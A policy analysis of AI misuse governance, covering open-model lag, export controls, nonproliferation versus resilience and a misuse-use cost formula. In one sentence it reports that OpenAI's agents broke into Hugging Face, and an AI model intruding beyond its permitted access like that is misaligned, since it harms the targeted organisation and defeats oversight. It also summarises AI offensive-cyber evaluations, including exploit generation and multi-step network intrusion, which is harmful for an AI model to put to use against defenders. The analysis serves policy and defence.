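Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend as much on the method as on the skill tested. Epoch AI's estimate of four months becomes six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of close enough that chance could explain the difference. Estimates for a single model can also vary widely. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall, but the model was only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

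Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Researchers also often test open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

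It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up there. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four. Months are also an imperfect measure because, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3*, AI now advances further in each month. A model four months behind today may therefore be missing more than one four months behind in 2024.

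### When open models caught up with Mythos

The Mythos models provide a direct test of how long a withheld capability stays rare. The British and American institutes' joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that open models had not yet caught up with them by July 2026, although one commentator had argued in June that they had. In July the institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the newest leading open model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

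In a second test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the network results apply more to small, badly protected companies than to a well-guarded bank.

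By December the gap had closed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, just under five months later. Defenders had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of those weights.

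Software companies can repair many flaws in seven months, but a hospital or water company may need years to replace old equipment. Defenders should also plan for the shorter estimates of the lag, since preparing a few months too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late.

### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should try to stop the spread instead of preparing for it. They compare dangerous AI with weapons of mass destruction, which governments try to keep from terrorists altogether. According to Toner, their plan has three parts: tracking advanced chips to limit where they go, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft or release, and building safeguards that keep models from helping attackers.

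AI may soon make it much easier to release a new pathogen or shut down critical infrastructure, and some people will try. If 100 groups get a sufficiently capable model and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Halving each group's chance of success would reduce this probability to about 39%, while limiting access to five of the groups would reduce it to about 5%.

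Toner accepts most of this argument, including the claim that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she doesn't think permanently restricting access would work, so she disagrees that it is the only way to manage the danger. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments would first guard enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is becoming easier to build in much the same way, so a permanent ban on a capability would require increasingly intrusive monitoring and still become less effective.

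The monitoring would eventually have to reach people's homes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The newest open models are still far too large for such a card. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte. That is about 17 times the memory of a top gaming card. Most people who want to use Ergo therefore have to rent computers, and the rental company could close the account of a customer it catches attacking others. Rental companies won't be able to stop attackers this way once a home computer can run an equally capable model.

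### Replies to Toner

Supporters of tighter control can answer that the best models will always be ahead of the ones attackers can download. A defender with a newer model could find flaws before attackers do, or design a vaccine against a virus that an older model helped make. Toner thinks this will work in some cases but treats it as one part of adaptation, not a reason to restrict access indefinitely. The results of Project Glasswing support her caution, since participants found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

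Open models also make delays in shipping security fixes more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to make. A better model could have helped Firefox's developers find the flaws sooner, but it would not have protected users while they waited for the update.

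Adaptation may also take longer than the buffer lasts, which is a harder problem for Toner. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. These risks are a good reason to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't make a permanent restriction any more feasible.

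Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, say they want only to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft of American models and give defenders time. She largely agrees with them. Many also worry about AI systems escaping human control, and she doesn't claim that adaptation would solve that problem.

Advocates of open models object even to a delay, partly because defenders use these models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Open models also let hospitals analyse patient records without sending them to another company and let researchers study a model's internal workings. Toner agrees that a permanent ban would be draconian and ineffective, but she criticises people who end the argument there, because the danger remains whether or not anyone can prevent the spread.

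### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this approach to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies would have had few restrictions, but most other countries would have faced limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. The rule also covered the weights of the largest closed models, but not weights already published. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

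The withdrawal left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not easily import the best American chips could rent time on them in another country. Under a new rule on 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers a subsidiary abroad if its ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

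The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt, so a Brazilian university may need a US licence for chips that such a company in Brazil can get without one.

By 5 December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to measure its effect on Chinese developers. Developers that lose overseas computing power may take longer to train each new model, but they may also find other chips or more efficient methods.

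A hypothetical example shows how much time slower releases could give defenders. Suppose each new model from a Chinese developer is two months behind the best closed model when it comes out, and falls one month further behind each month until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag would range from two to eight months and average five. If the rule doubled the time between releases to 12 months, the lag would range from two to 14 months and average eight. The rule would give defenders about three more months on average, assuming no other developer published a better open model in between.

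That assumption is doubtful, because the rule does not stop American companies from publishing weights. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese open model had been unavailable that day, attackers could still have downloaded a model about six months behind the frontier, rather than three. The White House's voluntary testing framework does not fill this gap either, since it reportedly does not cover open models so far.

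*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Washington overrates chip controls and should concentrate on the services through which people use AI, such as cloud platforms and identity checks. This is sensible for models that a company runs itself, but it helps less with open models, because someone who runs one on their own computer doesn't go through any of those services. Toner still sees a use for chip controls in limiting frontier development. Training the best models takes very many advanced chips, so the controls can reduce how many organisations can do it. They cannot stop individuals from getting a few graphics cards to run an open model at home.

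### Which misuse a delay can affect

Delaying the spread of strong models could postpone attacks that require nearly the best AI available. Autonomous attacks on company networks are the clearest example, because Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in November what the best open models could not do in July. Expert help with biological weapons may be another, although the table includes no direct measurement of it. AISI warns that its hacking results don't show how far behind open models are in other fields.

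A delay would make almost no difference to misuse that works with older or smaller models. Deepfake models of real people, voice cloning tools and chatbots that write fraud scripts have already spread to home computers. Shops and welfare offices have wrongly singled people out without using frontier models. The adaptation buffer for these kinds of misuse has ended, and chip controls can't restore it.

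### What people can do once a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes people less likely to use AI harmfully, because doing so is harder or because they fear punishment. Defence reduces the chance that a harmful use succeeds, and remedy limits the damage when one does. None of the three involves limiting the spread of the AI capability, so they apply equally to a closed model and a downloaded one.

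Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is a city's water supply. Avoidance could include better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice. Prosecution comes after an attack, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because its main purpose is to deter the next one. The threat of prosecution won't deter a group that is safe in a country that refuses to cooperate.

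Defences could include AI tools that find weaknesses in the water company's systems, as well as a network through which utilities warn one another about new attacks. These measures have to improve as attackers' models do. A security check that stopped every attack in June might miss one made using an open-weight model released in November.

If the attackers shut down the pumps anyway, remedies include backup equipment, a plan for rapid repairs and compensation for the people affected. A spare pump is equally useful however capable the attackers' model is, provided they can't reach the pump through the same network. But it costs money even in years without an attack, so it is easy to postpone.

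People adapt to some new dangers without being told to, but this is seldom sufficient. Bernardi and colleagues cite British pedestrian deaths, which fell partly because people took more care, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Those changes took decades. Water companies can install security updates within the five to seven months that Mythos stayed ahead, but they would have to start buying backup equipment long before a model could attack them.

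## What the measures reached, missed and cost

The nine cases differ in who did the harm, how strong a model they needed and what the measures achieved:

| Case and harm | Strength of model needed | Where the measure acted | Result | Cost to legitimate users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Weak; some run on a home computer | Image tool, platform, EU ban on supply | Fewer images on X, but some requests still worked | Risk that platforms delete lawful pictures | Downloaded models and private sharing |
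| Cloned voices and impersonation fraud | Weak | Phone carriers, banks, staff who call back | A carrier tightened its checks; banks returned 86% of eligible losses | Delayed payments, lower ratings for some honest calls | Cryptocurrency, transfers abroad, messaging apps |
| Face recognition in shops and automated hiring | Weak | The company using the system | A five-year ban for one chain; 18 audits from 391 employers | Audit fees and legal risk for employers that publish | One order binds one company; employers can exempt themselves |
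| Government use | Weak for scoring, frontier for military work | Agency rules, outside audits, contract terms | Two Dutch cities dropped their models; the Pentagon barred Claude | Cost of pilots; loss of a supplier | Agencies assess themselves and can change supplier |
| Misuse that AI companies find on their own services | Mostly below the strongest | Accounts and conversations | Bans and warnings to victims, sometimes after a break-in | False alarms, staff reading private chats | Open-weight models, stolen keys |
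| Catastrophic risks under compute-based rules | Frontier | The developer | Safety frameworks and tests; no known penalty under SB 53 | Paperwork for a few large developers | Small models, harms short of catastrophe |
| Hacking with powerful models that developers held back | Frontier | Release | Over 10,000 serious flaws found, few open-source repairs recorded | No access for outsiders; 19 days without Fable | Use inside the developer, slow repairs |
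| Biological weapons | Uncertain, probably near the frontier | Model answers, DNA orders | No major AI-enabled attack so far | Refused biology questions, customer checks | Open-weight models, suppliers that don't screen |
| The spread of withheld capabilities through open-weight models | Near the frontier | Chip exports, delayed releases | An open model matched Mythos 5 on some hacking tests within five months | Export licences, later access for researchers | Nobody can recall published weights |

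Most of these results are actions that companies and regulators took, such as paying refunds or closing accounts. None of the nine cases gives a reliable estimate of how much harm a measure prevented. Nobody measured abuse on Grok in the same way before and after X's restrictions, and biological attacks that didn't happen can't be counted.

Controls on frontier models would have prevented almost none of the harm in the first four cases, apart from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Use-based measures addressed that harm, though often years late.

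Weak models can also contribute to very serious harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 changed a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, and it predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. No compute threshold in force today would cover such a program. Somebody would still have to make the substance, so Anderljung and Hazell think checks by chemical suppliers probably matter more than restrictions on the software.

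### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell propose a formula for weighing the harm a measure prevents against the legitimate use it blocks:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the good from legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

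The Targetedness Ratio compares what the measure does to each:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

One sentence in their paper defines targetedness as the inverse of this ratio, but their equation and examples fit the version used here. A score above 1 means that the harm a measure prevents is greater than the good it destroys.

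Suppose people misuse a model once for every 100,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 20,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 20,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.2. Withholding the model from everyone stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and its score is 0.2. It fails because the good lost would be five times the harm avoided.

Suppose the developer releases the model with a monitor that catches 99% of misuse and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. If every block stops the request completely, the Targetedness Ratio is 990 and the score is 0.2 × 990 = 198. The monitor would block about 100 legitimate requests for each misuse, so 99% of its flags would be wrong. It still passes easily, because the harm from one misuse equals the benefit of 20,000 legitimate requests.

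That result depends on what the company does after a flag. If every false alarm led to a permanent ban, and each ban set an honest user back by 200 times the value of one request, the score would fall to 0.99. Automatic bans could therefore make a good monitor do more harm than good, while a quick appeal would limit the damage.

The result for withholding a model changes when misuse does very severe harm. If each misuse does 100 million times as much harm as one use does good, as a misuse that started a pandemic might, the Value Ratio is 1,000. Even withholding the model from everyone then passes the test, with a score of 1,000.

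The monitor would score 990,000 in that case, but the higher score doesn't make it the better choice. The monitor misses 1% of the harm, or 1 million units, where one unit is the value of one use. Withholding the model as well would prevent that remaining harm but lose the 99,900 uses the monitor had let through, so it would prevent about ten units of harm for each unit of good lost. In the milder example, it would prevent only 200 units of harm for the same loss. A regulator can use the score to judge whether a measure is worth having on its own, but choosing between measures requires knowing what each would add to those already in place.

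Some products have so little legitimate use that the harm from misuse outweighs it, which justifies a complete ban even if the misuse poses no risk of catastrophe. Anderljung and Hazell's examples are DeepNude (an early nudify app) and models built to strip watermarks from AI-made images. The same reasoning supports the EU's ban on nudify tools.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a figure for the average harm of a misuse, and nobody has a reliable one for catastrophes. If the harm of one misuse were 50,000 times the benefit of one legitimate use, instead of 100 million times, the Value Ratio would be 0.5 and withholding the model would fail the test. The monitor would pass with any multiple above about 100. Well-targeted measures are therefore easier to justify when people disagree about the size of a danger.

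People who lose access can also switch to another model. If nine in ten of the attackers caught in the first example switched to an equally good open-weight model, while honest users gave up, the monitor's score would drop from 198 to 19.8. The formula can account for this by lowering the monitor's effect on misuse, but somebody would have to find out how many attackers switch. That number will probably rise as open models improve.

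Anderljung and Hazell want the estimates to include side effects on other people, which can be large. They cite researchers at Microsoft and Google who estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. Blocking spammers made email more useful to everyone else. Restrictions can instead harm others if they keep academics from studying the most powerful models, because society then learns less about those models' weaknesses.

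The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A small convenience for millions of people can outweigh severe harm to a few, even if the few gain nothing from the system. A shop that uses face recognition may lose less to theft, but the customers it wrongly accuses are harmed.

The limited release of Mythos Preview imposed this kind of burden unevenly. *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026) points to the unequal access and argues that India needs to modernise or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure. Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* reports that the Indian government was asking both Anthropic and the US government for access. It cites a proposal to offer the model in tiers instead of restricting it completely. Even if the release satisfied the formula for the world as a whole,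 Indian defenders outside the programme had to prepare without the model. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the longer-term concern that restricting access concentrates control over AI.

The formula treats misuses and legitimate uses as separate events, so it doesn't fit welfare scoring well. Rotterdam's officials used one model on every recipient, and the harm came from using it as the city intended, so no filter could have separated the good requests from the bad ones. The city had to decide whether to use the model at all and what officials could do with its scores.

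### What 9,001 incidents show

Estimates of harm also depend on which harms people record. Allmendinger and colleagues put 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents, or 43%, in a category for malicious use, which covers fraud, intimate deepfakes, propaganda, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. Discrimination has its own category, so the share would be higher under the wide definition of misuse.

In 1,706 of the malicious cases, nearly half of the total, the researchers could not name an organisation that had provided or deployed the AI. A regulator who relied on duties for AI companies would not know whom to contact in those cases. By contrast, a bank can refund a scam victim without knowing which model the criminal used.

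The study mainly examined whether companies tell investors about such risks. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers compared 1,901 incidents with the filings companies made before and after them. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk in either set of filings. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

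Companies often gave little information even about the half that counted as disclosed. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk of false answers from its chatbot. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as propaganda or the concentration of power. A crash can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, but someone exposed to propaganda along with millions of others rarely has a claim against the company.

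Risk disclosure has improved. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk the company never mentioned, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. Only 6% of first-time disclosures came within a year after a similar incident at the same company, so companies seem to have responded more to general attention to AI after ChatGPT's release than to their own incidents.

These findings provide limited evidence about misuse, despite the total of 9,001. Malicious use made up only 8% of the incidents that the researchers could match to filings. Private companies don't make such filings, and one of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

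The databases are also a poor guide to how common each harm is, because they are biased towards what the English-language press covers. An OECD monitor that groups news reports supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents. A welfare recipient who never learns that a model flagged them will not appear. The databases contain allegations as well as established facts. The researchers counted a continuing episode as one incident, so millions of images from one chatbot could count the same as a single scam call.

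The researchers removed reports of hazards, meaning events in which AI could plausibly have led to harm but did not, so the database counts only harm that has already happened. It therefore can't show whether a government should spend more on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic or on helping people whom software has already harmed.

### Old harms and new abilities

People disagree about that choice partly because they disagree about what existing law can do. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that regulators should focus mainly on things AI newly makes possible. He thinks deepfakes, bias and misinformation mostly extend old problems, which existing laws can deal with after modest changes. He sees a new risk in biological weapons, because AI might let people without scientific training develop them, which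 only advanced state programmes could do before. Frazier adds that broad AI rules hurt small firms most, because small firms can't afford compliance departments.

Frazier treats privacy as a borderline case. Privacy rules usually assume that an organisation asks for information and a person agrees to share it. An AI system can instead infer a pregnancy from someone's purchases, creating sensitive information that the person never agreed to reveal. He accepts that people may reasonably disagree about whether this problem is new or a worse version of an old one.

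The cases support part of his argument. The FTC's case against Rite Aid and the FCC's fine for the fake Biden calls both rested on laws not written for AI. In another example, from Allmendinger and colleagues, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. The sum was large even for Meta, but the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the decision.

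The modest changes that Frazier mentions still take work. Ofcom found that British law did not let it investigate illegal images made by Grok's separate app. American victims had no federal deadline for the removal of intimate images until Congress set one, and British banks had only a voluntary refund code until regulators made refunds compulsory. Legislators and officials had to find time for each of these changes. If most of their attention goes to new AI abilities, the old laws may stay unchanged.

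*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms already documented. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

This objection is strong when a government postpones protection for people who are already losing jobs or benefits, but it is a weaker reason to ignore future dangers. The victims of a pandemic would be as real as those of a faulty welfare model, and a government that waited for documented harm would act too late to help them.

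### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prepare society for dangerous AI instead of trying to keep it out of people's hands. They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, both from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

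Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with "extraordinary" intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts before there is clear evidence of harm, if it burdens people who did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June had all three.

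Like Toner, they object that restrictions on models would have to keep growing. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to license releases, then restrict open models, and perhaps eventually control the movement of researchers. If training became much cheaper anyway, a country that had relied on restrictions would be unprepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than any person could. These include fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders in the same way, but not automatically. They want governments to pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies. They accept that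 limiting access to the strongest models may help for a short time.

Project Glasswing's backlog of repairs makes the comparison with fuzzers less reassuring. Defences can also develop new weaknesses while people repair the old ones. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks.

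Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for why governments neglect resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. This is also a problem for their own proposal, because a government that can't coordinate well enough to pass ordinary protections may not build resilience in time. A short delay in a model's release may be the only measure such a government can manage.

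They also note that hospitals, utilities and taxpayers would have to pay for resilience, while AI companies, which profit from the models, would pay nothing. A Jotwell review of the original essay points out that the case against restricting models does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or misinformation.

### Ball's objection to rules on use

Ball warns that many rules on use apply before anyone has done harm. His examples include Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the EU's requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights. Such rules can create paperwork across the whole economy without defining responsible use of AI. Ball would rather have regulators set measurable standards for the industries they oversee.

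New York's hiring law partly supports Ball's objection, because it requires a precise measurement but doesn't set an acceptable result. The objection doesn't apply to every use-based measure, though. The British refund rule makes a bank pay when a scam succeeds and lets it decide how to prevent others, without requiring it to write an assessment of its AI.

Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. This could give developers clear standards sooner than a new government agency would. But victims would lose a way to seek compensation, so the certifiers' standards would have to prevent at least as much harm as the threat of lawsuits does now.

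### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Part of the dispute over priorities is about whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public care less about present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

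The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

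Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing these harms. The increase in the third was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

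One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, where people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

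This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because they measured opinions after people had read five headlines, not after years of coverage, and they didn't study people who write laws or award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more careful and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

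Evidence about institutions is mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and privacy as well as frontier models, but a few days later Britain devoted most of its AI summit to frontier dangers.

Supporters of frontier controls may gain from talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raise public concern more effectively than extinction does. Concern about one kind of harm could help build support for measures against another, though a survey response is much easier to get than a vote or a donation.

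### Where the measures help each other

Some controls on models make later measures work better. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a provider put an invisible watermark in every image its model makes, so that platforms can recognise the image and label or remove it. Researchers have also shown how to give each copy of a model its own fingerprint, which can link an image to the user who had that copy. These methods are well targeted because they hardly affect honest users. They fail when someone removes the mark or uses a model without one.

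Delaying a model's release also helps later measures by extending the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare before a capability becomes widespread. Developers can in turn learn which abilities to test for when banks, police and AI companies report how criminals use existing models. For example, Anthropic found that hackers used its less capable models, which is a reason to test and monitor those models too.

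Both kinds of measure rely on some of the same basic work. *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda for AI Doomers* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could agree to support. Toner and Arnold, of Georgetown University, propose investing in independent auditors, incident reporting and better ways to measure AI systems. A city checking a welfare model for bias needs a reliable test, and so does a developer checking whether a model can help make a virus. The tests would differ, but both would need standards and trained people who don't work for the organisation they are checking.

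Openness can make a safeguard less effective. Anderljung and Hazell note that methods for detecting misuse often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when their locations are secret. But outsiders need some of those details to judge whether a company is treating honest users fairly. Independent auditors could examine the methods without publishing them.

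### Where they compete

Frazier's proposal that regulators focus mostly on new AI capabilities shows that the two kinds of measure can compete directly for regulators' attention. A public opinion survey would not detect a shift in that attention, because people could stay just as worried about biased hiring software while an agency moved its inspectors elsewhere.

Agencies already lack resources for both kinds of measure. New York's consumer department relied on complaints to enforce the city's hiring law. In 2025 Ball reported that the US office in charge of chip export controls lacked money and depended on outdated computer systems, even though both parties supported the controls. The office is part of the Commerce Department, which would also have to write DNA screening rules under the Senate's bill. Congress could give the department more duties without enough staff to carry them out.

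Neither approach has consistently won the competition for legislative time. The EU kept its timetable for rules on the largest models and delayed its rules on high-risk uses by 16 months. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers, while Colorado repealed its broad law on AI discrimination before the main duties took effect. Congress, however, passed the Take It Down Act, and bills that would let officials stop a frontier model have not yet become law.

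EU legislators did decide who would have to wait, but even that choice is not clear evidence that the frontier rules took resources from the others. The standards and national authorities might have been just as late if the Act had contained no frontier rules.

Toner blames some of the lost time on disagreement among people who want regulation. After ChatGPT's release, legislators who asked five experts what to do could get five different answers. She also criticises opposing a bill because it deals with only one problem, since Congress is very unlikely to agree on a law that covers everything. Meanwhile, companies were spending tens of millions of dollars lobbying in Washington. Arnold warned that if the two camps kept fighting, both could lose to businesses with little interest in regulating either kind of risk.
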